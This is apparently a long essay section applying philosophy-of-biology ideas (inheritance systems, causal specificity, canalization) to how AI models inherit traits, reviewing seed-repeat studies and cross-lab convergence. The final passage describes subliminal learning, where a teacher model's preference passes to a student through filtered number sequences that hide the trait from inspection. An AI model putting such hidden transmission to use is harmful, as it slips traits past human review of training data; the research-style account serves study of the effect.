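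The philosopher Jeff Foss accepted the first three systems but not the fourth. He argued that meanings shade into one another, so they have no units that could evolve as genes do. Jablonka and Lamb agreed that there is no precise measure of meaning, but said the same of the function of a DNA sequence, which biologists still study. They conceded more to Anne Warlaumont and Rick Dale, who complained that the book neglected how behavioural and symbolic inheritance work together when children learn language. A specification needs the same kind of joint treatment when engineers both follow it and train a network on it.

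In another commentary, Susan Blackmore argued that culture is moving from loose reconstruction towards exact copying, as printing presses, computer programs and web servers replace memory and word of mouth. The reply was that most human imitation, apart from copying by machines, still depends on understanding and goals. AI laboratories rely heavily on both exact copying and reconstruction, since their computers copy files exactly while their engineers interpret papers and advice. Luc Steels argued in his commentary that an imitator must already know which features matter, as an English speaker imitating Chinese tends to miss the tones. In distillation, developers decide this in advance by choosing which outputs the student model has to match.

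### Counting channels in AI

The count of four does not carry over to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an inheritance *system*, a way of storing and transmitting differences, from an inheritance *channel*, a route to the next generation. DNA is one system that uses more than one channel, because organisms inherit it through both the cell nucleus and mitochondria. Jablonka and Lamb's four categories are systems in this sense, although people often call them channels.

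Weights, code, settings, tokenizers and datasets are all passed on through the same system, digital files, but they reach the next model by different routes. AI has many more than four such routes, but perhaps three systems: files that computers copy, behaviour that a new network learns from an older one's outputs, and practices that people learn from one another. These systems overlap, because the older network's outputs usually reach the new one as files.

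In 2010, Helanterä and Uller proposed a different classification, based on how inheritance affects evolution, with three categories: transmission from parent to offspring, induction of changes by the environment between generations, and acquisition from other individuals or sources. This classification transfers to AI more easily because it does not depend on how cells or brains work. Continued training is transmission, a change in public text that alters every laboratory's next model is induction, and learning from a rival's research paper is acquisition. Distillation is transmission if the teacher is the laboratory's own older model and acquisition if it belongs to a rival. That difference matters more than the shared technique when tracing where a trait came from.

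Jablonka and Lamb's properties remain useful as questions about each resource, even though the mappings fail. The most practical question is whether something can be passed on without being expressed. Weights and code can both carry a fault that no test has revealed, so a model's good test results do not show that its successor will be free of the fault.

Their account also draws attention to traits that move from one channel to another. Waddington used the term *genetic assimilation* for a process in which a trait that first appears in response to the environment gradually comes to depend on it less, because selection favours genes that produce the trait more readily. Similarly, a developer can first obtain a behaviour through standing instructions and later train the model to behave that way without them. The developer's route is shorter because genetic assimilation depends on selection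 spreading suitable gene variants, whereas a developer can train the weights directly on answers the model gave while following the instructions.

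## Measuring which causes make the difference to a model's traits

A complete list of what reaches a new model would not show how much each item contributes to the model's traits. Critics of parity accept that development needs many causes, but their main argument is that some of these causes control the outcome far more finely than others. The philosopher James Woodward illustrated the difference with a radio, whose power switch determines only whether anything plays, while its tuning dial selects among many stations. Those who defend a special role for genes think DNA is like the dial and many other parts of the cell are like the switch.

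### Causes that actually vary

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, based the case against parity on actual difference makers. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, gives the definitions in full. A factor X is *the* actual difference maker for a trait Y in a population if four conditions hold:

- X causes Y, meaning that some intervention on X would change Y;
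- Y actually varies in the population;
- the relation between X and Y holds across the values that other factors actually take there;
- the actual variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y.

Under the last condition, individuals with the same X must have the same Y, and giving every individual the same X must remove the differences in Y. Copying any other factor's value from one individual to the rest must leave Y unchanged. A cause that accounts for only part of the variation in Y is *an* actual difference maker, and one that accounts for none of it is a potential difference maker.

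If ten models differ in their training data and their random seeds, and both affect how often the models apologize, the data are only one of the actual difference makers. Laboratories seldom vary only one factor, so a sole actual difference maker is probably rare in AI outside deliberate experiments.

A single cause rarely accounts for all the differences in animals and plants either. Waters argued that DNA alone accounts for the differences among RNA molecules in bacteria. But animal and plant cells *splice* many of their RNA copies, cutting out some pieces and joining the rest, and they can splice copies of one gene in several ways to make different proteins. The agents that control splicing therefore also make an actual difference. Waters replied that DNA is still the more specific cause, because many different changes in DNA produce many different changes in the product.

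Weber supports Stegmann's objection about experiments in which nothing varies with an example from living cells. The reticulocyte, an immature red blood cell, makes only haemoglobin. Its genes make no actual difference to which protein it produces, yet biologists describe their role as they do in any other cell. Waters could answer that if every cell were like this, nobody would have thought of genes as carrying information.

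Similarly, a laboratory that trains a single model has no population of differing models to compare, but its engineers will still say that the model can produce French because of the French text in its data. They mean that training on other text would have given a different result, which is a claim about possible variation.

### From dials to bits

Woodward's account of fine-grained influence, which Weber quotes, concerns possible variation. The cause and the effect must each have many possible states. Each state of the cause should lead to only one state of the effect, few states of the cause should lead to the same effect, and almost every state of the effect should have some state of the cause that produces it. The ideal is a one-to-one mapping. Copying DNA into its first RNA copy meets this ideal, but translating RNA into protein falls short because several triplets of RNA letters can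 stand for the same amino acid.

Influence of this kind comes in degrees, and Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to measure it. The first author is the Griffiths of Griffiths and Gray, so the measure did not come from an opponent of parity. It relies on *entropy*, the average uncertainty about an outcome:

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

Here p(e) is the probability of each possible effect e. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty that a single evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, because two such questions identify the right one. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The causal specificity of a cause C for an effect E is then

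I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

The last term is the average uncertainty about the effect that remains after someone sets the cause to a known value. The result is the mutual information between the effect and interventions on the cause.

The hat on the C means somebody set the value rather than observing it. Suppose half of all laboratories use one brand of chip and train on formal prose, while the other half use another brand and train on casual prose. Anyone who knows the brand can predict a model's style, so brand and style share 1 bit of information. But if swapping the chips without changing the text would change no model's style, the brand has a causal specificity of 0.

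### Four corpora and a learning rate

An invented example shows how the scores depend on what varies. A laboratory can train a model on any of four corpora, or bodies of text, and each gives the model a distinct tone. The learning rate has two settings, one that works and one that ruins training and leaves the model with no recognizable tone.

| What varies | Corpus (bits) | Learning rate (bits) |
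|---|---|---|
| Only the corpus, evenly; the rate always works | 2 | 0 |
| Only the rate, evenly; every laboratory uses the same corpus | 0 | 1 |
| Both, independently and evenly | 1 | 1 |
| Both, but the rate works in nine runs out of ten | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| Both, but the rate works in one run out of ten | 0.2 | 0.47 |

In the third row, half the runs fail and each tone appears in one run out of eight, so

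H(E) = ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 2 bits

If we know the corpus, we are uncertain only about whether training worked, which is 1 bit. If we know the learning rate, 2 bits of uncertainty remain when training works and 0 when it does not, for an average of 1 bit. Knowing either cause therefore reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so each cause scores 1 bit.

More generally, if the rate works in a fraction p of runs, the corpus scores 2p bits and the learning rate scores

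h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The corpus ranks higher when more than half the runs work, and the learning rate ranks higher when fewer than half do. A team struggling to train a new kind of network could therefore find that its settings matter most, then find a year later, once most runs work, that its data matter most, even though the causal relations have not changed.

One asymmetry does hold for every choice of p. The learning rate can never score more than 1 bit, while the corpus can score 2, because the rate has only two effects for any given corpus. Biologists draw a similar contrast between instructive causes and permissive ones, such as a protein whose mere presence triggers the formation of an entire body part. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) uses formal measures of causation to explore whether specificity can clarify this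 contrast. In this example, the learning rate is permissive because the model has no tone without a working rate, but the rate does not select the tone.

The scores also depend on how finely the observer describes the trait. If two of the corpora produce formal tones and two produce casual ones, an observer who records only "formal" or "casual" will give the corpus 1 bit instead of 2, and one who records only whether training succeeded will give it 0.

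Describing the effect in finer detail can also raise a cause's score. Suppose a training program accepts 2³² random seeds, and each leads to slightly different weights. If everything else is fixed and all seeds are equally likely, the seed scores 32 bits for the exact weights, far more than a choice among four corpora could, but it might score almost nothing for the model's tone.

The seed has a high score in bits, but it is not plausibly a plan of the model. An engineer can find a seed that gives a desired set of weights only by trying seeds one after another, so the seed offers very little practical control. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a cause is privileged in the way that defenders of genes claim genes are.

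### DNA against splicing

Griffiths and colleagues used the measure to compare DNA with splicing as causes of RNA sequence. Weber reviews their figures in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* The fruit fly gene DSCAM has 38,016 splice variants. Among the neurons of one fly's brain, which all have the same DNA, splicing scores 15.2 bits and DNA scores 0. Humans have two related genes with three variants each, which gives 1.6 bits for splicing and 1 bit for DNA. For a class of about 100 vertebrate genes with some 150 variants each, splicing scores 7.2 bits and DNA scores 6.6.

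These figures undermine the claim that DNA is always the most specific cause. Weber objects that the calculations treat all splice variants as equally common, which is unlikely in any real population. If one of three variants made up 90 percent of the molecules and the others 5 percent each, splicing would score about 0.6 bits instead of 1.6. But the fly result does not depend on exact frequencies, because DNA that does not vary scores 0 however common each splice variant is.

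Weber's main reply is that we should measure possible variation rather than actual variation, which changes too much from one population to another. He argues that splicing has no possible variation beyond what already occurs. The splicing machinery cuts RNA where it recognizes certain short signals. If it changed to recognize different signals, it would probably find none in the same RNA, and splicing would stop. DNA, by contrast, can mutate into a vast number of other sequences. Each letter that can vary freely among four kinds adds 2 bits to the score for RNA sequence, so eight such letters give 16 bits, or 65,536 possible sequences, which is more than the fly's 38,016 splice variants.

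Counting every possible change creates a different problem, which Weber also raises. Transfer RNA molecules bring amino acids to the growing protein, and each molecule matches a particular triplet of letters in the messenger RNA. Someone who could swap these molecules after every step could make almost any protein of a given length from the same messenger RNA. Transfer RNA would then be about as specific a cause as DNA, although biologists regard it as part of the machinery that makes proteins.

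The same can be done with a tokenizer. A network receives only numbers, so if someone could reset the tokenizer after every word, they could encode a French novel as the numbers that normally represent a medical record. By this reasoning, the tokenizer would control what the model learns as finely as the text does.

Weber excludes such cases by counting only *biologically normal* interventions, which are changes that natural processes such as mutation could also cause and that the organism could survive. The idea comes from Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe's work on everyday reasoning. If a student fails a test, it is more useful to consider what would have happened if the student had not been out drinking the night before than to note that the student would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher. Weber argues that, among the causes that can vary normally, DNA and messenger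 RNA (the RNA that cells translate into protein) are by far the most specific for protein sequence.

This is a reasonable account of what biologists usually want to know, but it doesn't transfer well to AI because training has no equivalent of natural mutation to determine which changes are normal. The nearest substitute is the usual practice of AI laboratories, which can change within a year.

The survival condition has a clearer equivalent, which is that training must still work. In the example of the four corpora, this condition excludes the ruinous learning rate, so the corpus scores 2 bits and the learning rate scores 0. But the learning rate made a difference only through that ruinous value. Weber can justify the condition in biology because biologists largely want to explain how organisms stay alive. Engineers often want to know why a training run failed, so the excluded cases may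 be the ones that interest them.

Even in biology, Weber has to make an exception to the condition for lethal mutations, which are common. He asks us to suppose that something else compensates for the harm they do. A defender of parity can fairly ask why transfer RNA should not get a similar allowance. Weber answers that changing the genetic code after every step would be much further from a cell's normal working. That is true, but it makes normality a matter of degree too.

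### Whether specificity defeats parity

Griffiths and colleagues used the same measure as Weber but drew the opposite conclusion. In *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, Ferreira Ruiz (2021) doubts that more biological detail will settle the dispute, because specificity combines two independent properties. *Repertoire* is the number of states that the cause and effect can take. *Connectedness* is how close the mapping between those states is to one-to-one. An on/off switch has a tiny repertoire and perfect connectedness, so one could call it minimally specific by the first property or maximally specific by the second.

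The measure can hide such differences. Applied to training data, with equal probabilities throughout, Ferreira Ruiz's cases would look like this:

- two corpora, each with its own tone;
- four corpora, of which two produce one tone and two produce another;
- two corpora, each of which produces either of two tones at random, making four tones in all.

The corpus scores 1 bit in all three cases. Ferreira Ruiz concludes that the measure misrepresents both properties, partly because it does not depend on the full range of the cause. This conclusion seems too strong, since Griffiths and colleagues insist that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. A researcher can also tell the cases apart by reporting the entropies of the cause and the effect beside the score. These are 1 and 1 bits in the first case, 2 and 1 in the second, and 1 and 2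 in the third.

A harder problem is whether a difference of degree can make something a special kind of cause. As Ferreira Ruiz explains, defenders of parity can say that the causes all have the same property, only in different amounts, while their opponents can say that a large enough difference is what they meant by a special kind of cause. According to *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, most philosophers of biology, including some formerly associated with parity, now accept that biologists are at least sometimes right to privilege certain causes, but they still disagree about which causes and why.

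A cause's score depends on the population, but this does not mean that all causes contribute equally. Once someone has specified the population and the trait, the scores are matters of fact, regardless of how important a laboratory considers its architecture. *Causal selection in context* (2025) describes a similar view, on which scientists' interests set the aim of an explanation but do not determine which causes have the properties that serve it.

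The dependence does support a more modest parity, in which no resource is privileged in every population and for every trait. Weber accepts part of this, suggesting that a continuum of more and less specific causes could replace the old division between components that carry information and those that do not.

The ranking of causes may last longer in biology than in AI. DNA sequences vary throughout the living world, while the genetic code that transfer RNA implements is almost the same in every organism. AI laboratories have no comparably stable pattern. If rival laboratories began training on nearly the same text, data would explain little of the difference among their models, even if it had explained much of it before.

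A resource with a low score may also still be important for heredity. Mameli distinguishes inheriting a feature from inheriting a difference. A corpus that every laboratory uses scores 0, but it may be the main reason their models and those models' successors are alike. A ranking by specificity would therefore leave out whatever a lineage keeps constant.

### What an experimenter would have to vary

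To score training *data*, a laboratory would train models on several datasets, keep everything else the same, and sort the finished models by some trait. No cause can score more than the entropy of the outcomes, so if the test sorts models into eight kinds, the limit is 3 bits, however many datasets are possible. The laboratory also has to specify which datasets it is choosing among and how often it chooses each. Choosing between English and Chinese text could give a very different score from choosing between two settings of one filter, although both vary the data.

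For *architecture*, it is hard to decide what to hold constant. A larger network needs more computation to process the same text, so an experimenter can fix the amount of text or the amount of computation, but not both. Betker's observation about architectures implies that architecture would score close to 0 among networks large enough to learn the data.

*Hardware* affects models both directly and through engineers' decisions. Different chips may round numbers slightly differently, which can change the exact weights while perhaps leaving broad traits untouched. An experimenter could measure this effect by running identical code on several kinds of chip. Engineers who get chips with more memory may also decide to build a larger network. The score for hardware includes that decision if the experimenter assigns the chips and lets the engineers respond, but not if the experimenter fixes the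 architecture.

The effect of *institutional rules* can't be measured while holding the intermediate steps fixed. Suppose a laboratory requires a second team to approve every source of data. The rule affects a model only through what people do to the data, so if the data is held fixed, the rule will always score 0. To measure its effect, someone would have to assign the rule at random to comparable teams and let each team build its own models. Few laboratories could afford to do this with large models, so the influence of rules will probably be the hardest to measure.

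Some rules also act after training. A rule that engineers must discard any model that fails a certain test doesn't change any training run. It therefore scores 0 if the population is every model the laboratory trains, but it may score well above 0 if the population is only the models that are released or used as the starting point for a successor.

The *random seed* is the easiest factor to vary, because an engineer just changes one number and trains again. In continued training, inherited weights replace random ones, so the equivalent experiment would start from different checkpoints. Repeated runs with different seeds also matter for scoring every other cause, because they show how much uncertainty about the trait remains once that cause is set.

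In the example of the four corpora, suppose the learning rate always works, but one run in ten produces one of the other three tones at random. The corpus then scores about 1.4 bits instead of 2. A laboratory that trained only once on each corpus could not detect this, because a single run per corpus cannot show how much the tone varies between runs. About two times in three, the laboratory would calculate the full 2 bits.

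## What repeated training runs show about the reliability of traits

A few groups have trained small language models many times with the same recipe but different random seeds, which shows how reliably each trait appears. We can use their results to draw conclusions about inheritance only if we know why a trait recurs across runs, a kind of question biologists have long debated.

### Two reasons why a trait recurs

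Waddington introduced canalization in the 1940s to explain why embryos so reliably develop into normal bodies. Ariew (1996) notes in *Innateness and Canalization* that Waddington defined it as a capacity to reach a definite end result despite variation in the initial situation and in the conditions met during development.

Waddington illustrated the idea with a ball rolling down a sloping surface that branches into valleys. The ball is the developing trait, and each valley is a course that development can take. After a light push up the side of its valley, the ball rolls back down. A harder push can send it over the ridge into another valley, and a different trait develops. Deeper valleys require a harder push. Waddington also drew the underside of the surface, with points on it tied to genes, to show that mutations can reshape the valleys.

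Selection can also change how a trait develops. Ariew describes an experiment in which Waddington exposed fruit fly embryos to ether vapour and some grew a second thorax. After about twenty generations of selection for this response, some flies grew the second thorax without ether.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stefan Linquist argues that the landscape describes canalization without explaining it, because it leaves out what corrects deviations.

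A trait can also recur without buffering, because every generation receives the same inputs. Practically everyone believes that water quenches thirst, but only because everyone drinks water. Humans also acquire typical gut bacteria from outside the body. If either input were missing, development would not make up for it.

A trait is always buffered against some particular factor. The encyclopedia gives an example from Griffiths and the philosopher Edouard Machery. A male cowbird's song depends rather little on the songs of other males, while a song sparrow's depends on them heavily. But the cowbird's song is much more sensitive to how females respond during courtship, so neither bird's song is simply "more innate" than the other's. Griffiths and Machery add that researchers may call a trait buffered only because nobody has thought to test the factor that affects it.

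Developmental systems theory expects traits to recur both because development is buffered and because the resources it needs are steadily supplied. Griffiths and Stotz credit Waddington with explaining development by the behaviour of a whole system, but point out that his system consisted of genes and left out the environment, which they include. Parents and other members of the species help provide what the young need, as a flock does for young cowbirds, and this steady supply can make traits recur just as buffering can. Sometimes one resource works in both ways, as the mallard embryo's voice does.

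Training recipes could also combine consistent inputs with robustness to chance. A laboratory uses much the same data and code each time, and its engineers have good reason to keep settings that let training succeed whatever the random seed.

### Fifty runs of one recipe

The largest public set of repeated runs comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extends Pythia, a family of language models whose makers had published the data, code and checkpoints. Pythia had one run of each size. For five sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights, *PolyPythias* added nine runs with new seeds, 45 in all, for a total of ten per size. Every run used the same settings and the same corpus, a 300-billion-token collection of English documents called the Pile. The seed changed the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches, so the runs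 varied both the start of development and the conditions during it.

The runs of each size mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. They agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often two models give the same answer and pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. On two of the tests, they found a kappa of about 0.5 between the run with seed 0 and the others at the end of training. If each question had four options and the models chose them equally often, chance agreement would be 25 percent, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. The total score is therefore well buffered against the seed, but which questions a model gets right is much less so.

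Some traits appear to vary because the test is poor. Scores for gender bias differed widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that unreliable benchmarks, some of them small or badly written, explain this more than real differences in bias. Unless researchers also check how much a test's results vary when repeated on the same model, they may mistake noise in the test for weak canalization.

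Two runs of the largest model size, those with seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes (sudden jumps in prediction error) and sharp drops in accuracy. To investigate, van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and spread, and fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, missed the usual step to the fourth, and later returned to a state from earlier in training.

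In Waddington's picture, the two outlier runs were balls that had left their valley. Their weights began to deviate long before their test scores fell, but this is of limited use as a warning. Van der Wal and colleagues could predict a run's final performance from its states only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and they fitted the regression to only ten runs of that model size, including the two outliers.

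Two failures in fifty runs is a fairly good record, but both were among the ten runs at the largest size. That is a much worse rate, though ten runs are too few to show whether larger models fail more often. A laboratory that saw a loss spike in an expensive run might go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again with another seed. Engineers would then provide part of the buffering, and the laboratory's released models would look more reliable than its training runs are.

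### Four phases of agreement

Test scores hide much of what differs between two models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s. It is zero when the models agree completely. Suppose one model expects "mat" with probability 0.6 and "floor" with 0.4, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both would answer "mat", so a multiple-choice test would find no difference, but the divergence is about 0.45 bits.

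Fehlauer and colleagues took five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and averaged the divergence over 4,662 tokens of text the models had not trained on. The average divergence went through four phases.

| Phase | Training steps | Agreement between runs | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Giving every token nearly the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | Learning how common each token is |
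| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | Starting to use the preceding text |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models | Getting better at using long passages |

The untrained models agree because they have learned nothing, and in the second phase they agree because they are all learning the same simple word frequencies. This early agreement has little to do with buffering. The models then separate, even though they all keep getting better at predicting text. Evidently, a model can be partly right about how context affects the next word in several ways, and the seed influences which one it learns first.

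The fourth phase looks more like canalization, since the runs have separated and now move back together. Runs of the larger models converge faster, while those of the smallest hardly converge at all and finish about as far apart as they began. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, one of the two outliers at the largest size, which if anything should have made the largest models look less alike.

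Agreement between runs also depends on the word. Runs end up close together on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they disagree more at the end of training than at the start. A model retrained with a new seed would probably have almost the same grammar, but it might handle an obscure name differently.

Buffering and the shared corpus could both help explain why the runs reconverge. All the runs are learning to predict the same text, and if each predicted it perfectly, they would all give the same probabilities. The corpus therefore determines where the valley lies. The training procedure, given a large enough network, buffers the runs against scattering by bringing them into that valley.

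These results come from the same models as the first study, so they are not independent of it. Fehlauer and colleagues also examined MultiBERT, a set of repeated training runs of a different kind of language model, one that fills in missing words. Its published checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases, but they do show the later divergence and reconvergence.

### Stages that come round again

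Repeated training runs share the order of events as well as the result. Van der Wal and colleagues found that runs of one size usually changed state at about the same step. In the models with 160 million weights, for instance, the second change came at around step 18,000, give or take 800. Across all sizes, performance began to improve at about step 1,000. Earlier research had found that *induction heads* form at around this point. These parts of a network find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

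Similar stages occur in other architectures, including older recurrent networks that read text one token at a time. The transformer design that most current language models use is therefore unlikely to be the sole cause. One plausible cause is the text itself, since a network can greatly reduce its errors by learning which words are common before it learns anything subtler.

The training schedule may also explain some of the regular timing across runs. In the Pythia recipe, the learning rate rises during a warm-up period and then gradually falls. The models' internal representations of language change fastest at about step 2,000, when the warm-up ends, and more slowly as the learning rate declines. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warm-up may have distorted the early phases they observed. Changing the schedule while keeping the data the same would show how much of the timing depends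 on the schedule.

### When identical setups disagree

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (August 2026) reported much less consistent results in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*. They tested a technique in which a network trains briefly on an artificial language of nested brackets before training on ordinary text. An earlier study had reported, from a single run, that this reduced the text needed to reach a given performance by 33 percent. Riazhskykh and colleagues repeated the comparison in six European languages, with several bracket languages and two tokenizers, and trained every setup with three seeds.

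The study's smallest models covered 48 combinations of language and setup, with three runs of each. The technique helped in every run for 20 combinations, hurt in every run for 6, and helped with some seeds but hurt with others for the remaining 22. If each run had been a coin toss, about 6 combinations would have shown a gain in all three runs, so the technique probably does help in some settings, most clearly in English. But a single run would often have given the wrong impression.

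This is compatible with the stability of PolyPythias. Riazhskykh and colleagues measured the gap between two trained models, which can be small compared with either model's performance. If chance moves each model's score up or down by about one point, we can still tell that a model scores near 60, but not reliably whether it is half a point better than another. Their models were also trained on only about 655 million tokens, roughly 0.2 percent of the number used for each PolyPythias model, so training may have stopped before different runs became similar again.

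Laboratories choose between recipes by comparing small differences of this sort. If they compare single runs, they will sometimes keep a change that did nothing and pass it on to later models. A recipe can therefore accumulate settings that were kept because of a lucky seed, even when the broad abilities of its models are highly repeatable.

### What a change of seed leaves untested

The PolyPythias runs all used the same corpus, so their similarity shows that the models' traits are buffered against changes of seed, but not that the traits would persist if the data changed. As with the cowbird, a trait can be insensitive to one influence and very sensitive to another. A model might learn the same habit with every seed because it learns it from a large part of the corpus, and not acquire the habit if trained without that part. Testing this requires experiments that deliberately change the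 corpus or the starting weights.

The seed also changed both the starting weights and the batches, so comparing two runs does not show which of these caused a difference between them.

Repeated runs of base models also provide little evidence about the traits that people notice in a chat assistant. Tone, refusals and stock phrases come largely from post-training, which none of these models went through. The models are also tiny by current standards. Larger networks reconverged faster, which suggests that very large ones might agree more closely across runs, but that extrapolates far beyond the sizes in the study.

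### Models from different laboratories

Training runs at separate laboratories differ in nearly everything, including the seed, the code, the data mixture and the staff. If the resulting models still resemble one another, either the resemblance must be robust to much more than a change of seed, or the laboratories must share more than it appears.

The best-known proposal about such resemblance is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues published in 2024. A *representation* is the pattern of numbers that an input produces inside a network. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that, as models grow and improve, their representations approach one ideal form that reflects the statistical structure of the world. This should happen regardless of a model's architecture or whether it learned from text or images. *The Concept of Representation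 in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

Huh and colleagues compared text models with image models on 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to its caption, and the ten pictures that an image model represents as most similar to the picture itself. The score is the share of the ten that the two lists have in common. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

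Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more items to choose from. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but the two lists of ten hardly ever share an item. When few items are available, both models may match a picture of a car with the only other car. With millions, the image model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Two models of the same kind continued to agree as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that the earlier trend of stronger language models coming closer to image models does not hold for recent ones.

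This counts against the idea that the world alone makes models alike in detail. Text models and image models learn about the same world from different kinds of data, so if only models of the same kind are alike in detail, the kind of data probably contributes much to the resemblance.

Shared architecture may contribute too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The trained models scored 0.612 on average, whereas models with random weights scored 0.864. Training had made them less alike, as it did in the sharp-divergence phase of the repeated runs. Similarity between trained models therefore needs to be compared with a baseline before it can be credited to learning. The result does not prove that architecture produces most of that similarity, since trained networks could be alike for different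 reasons from untrained ones. The trained models resembled one another mainly in how they process their input, and much less in how they reason towards an answer.

A study of four language models, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), points more directly to shared text. Concepts related only by topic, such as "doctor" and "hospital", formed clear groups in three of the four models. Synonyms whose wording disguised their shared meaning formed clear groups in only one, a model from Mistral. If the models had converged on meaning, the synonyms should have grouped at least as well as the related concepts. The result better fits the explanation that the models learned which words tend to occur near one another in similar collections of text, though the study leaves the question open.

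### Do the models answer alike?

Similar representations need not produce similar answers, and Koepke and colleagues mention research in which models behaved alike although their internal representations differed. For traits such as tone or typical mistakes, it makes more sense to compare the models' answers, as the *LLM DNA* and *PhyloLM* projects do to trace ancestry. Those methods can work only because related models give more similar answers than unrelated ones, so models from different companies have not all converged on the same behaviour.

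High agreement between two good models does not by itself show that their developers shared anything, because models that are usually right will usually give the same answer. Suppose two companies' models take a test with four options and one right answer per question, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will give the same answer to about 65 percent of the questions if each is right 80 percent of the time, and to about 90 percent if each is right 95 percent of the time.

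Shared mistakes are better evidence. When both models are wrong, they should choose the same wrong option about a third of the time if each picks at random among the three wrong options. A much higher rate would suggest a common cause without identifying it. The models may have been trained on the same misleading web page, one may have learned from the other, or the wrong option may simply be plausible.

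Repeated runs of one company's training recipe help show how much a trait depends on the laboratory. If two such runs agreed on the trait more closely than two companies' models did, the gap would be a rough measure of the laboratory's contribution. If the agreement were equally close, coming from the same laboratory would make no difference to that trait. Few companies could afford this comparison for their largest models, which would each have to be trained at least twice.

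### Buffering, shared data or copying

The PolyPythias runs resemble one another even though none learned from another's output. Their training corpus, the Pile, dates from 2020, before text from chat assistants was widespread on the web, so copying cannot explain the resemblance. Small models can therefore become quite similar through a shared corpus, a shared training recipe and buffering against chance.

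Buffering can explain why differences in seed or minor settings don't make models diverge, but it does not explain why models from separate laboratories develop similar traits. Public text is the most likely shared source of their general abilities and word associations, since any laboratory can collect much the same web pages. Similar architectures and published training methods probably contribute too. Comparing models with human brains, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* proposes, could help separate the effects of a shared world from those of a shared corpus, because people also learn about the world in many ways other than reading.

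Copying is more plausible for the narrower habits of assistants. A laboratory may train on a rival's answers, either deliberately or because those answers have spread across the web. Similarity scores alone cannot show whether this happened, but timing can sometimes rule it out. If two models shared a habit before either laboratory had access to the other's output, neither copied it from the other. The altered-copy test would give stronger evidence of copying. If a rival's next model acquired an invented word or peculiar error that had previously appeared only in one company's model, shared public data from before that first model's release could not be the cause.

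Within a single lineage, too, a new model may resemble its predecessor only because all models of its time resemble one another. Lewontin's conditions require offspring to resemble their parents more than the rest of the population, so researchers would have to compare each new model with competing models as well as with its predecessor.

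## Experiments that change one inherited factor at a time

Each seed in the PolyPythias runs changed both the starting weights and the order of the data. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to train models with every combination of the two, so that some pairs of models share both, some share only the starting weights, some share only the data order, and some share neither. Leaving out a combination can mislead, as with the invented plants that grow tall as genotype A in sand or genotype B in clay. Someone who planted both genotypes only in sand would wrongly conclude that genotype alone determines height.

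The parity thesis is a claim about how the words "information" and "coding" apply, so no experiment can refute it. But people who treat one resource as the plan generally expect it to matter most whatever the other resources are. A crossed experiment can test that expectation, which makes it the nearest thing to a direct test of parity. If shared starting weights had a large effect with any data, while shared data had none with any starting weights, it would be hard to treat the two as equals. If the effect of each depended on the other, neither would look much like a plan.

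The most thorough crossed experiment so far measures how well a preference passes from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. This is a narrower measure than overall resemblance.

### A preference that passes through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) follow the same procedure in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They give a chat model, the teacher, standing instructions to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. After removing any output that mentions the trait, they take a fresh copy of the same model, without the instructions, and fine-tune it on 10,000 of the sequences. They then ask this copy, the student, 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is. The student names cats more often than before, although it was fine-tuned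 only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues used owls in their main experiment, and found that computer code and written-out reasoning can also carry a preference.

This counts as inheritance under the altered-copy test because a change to the teacher reappears in the student. However, a person reading the training file would not find the trait in it. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same model, but not between models that had started from different random weights.

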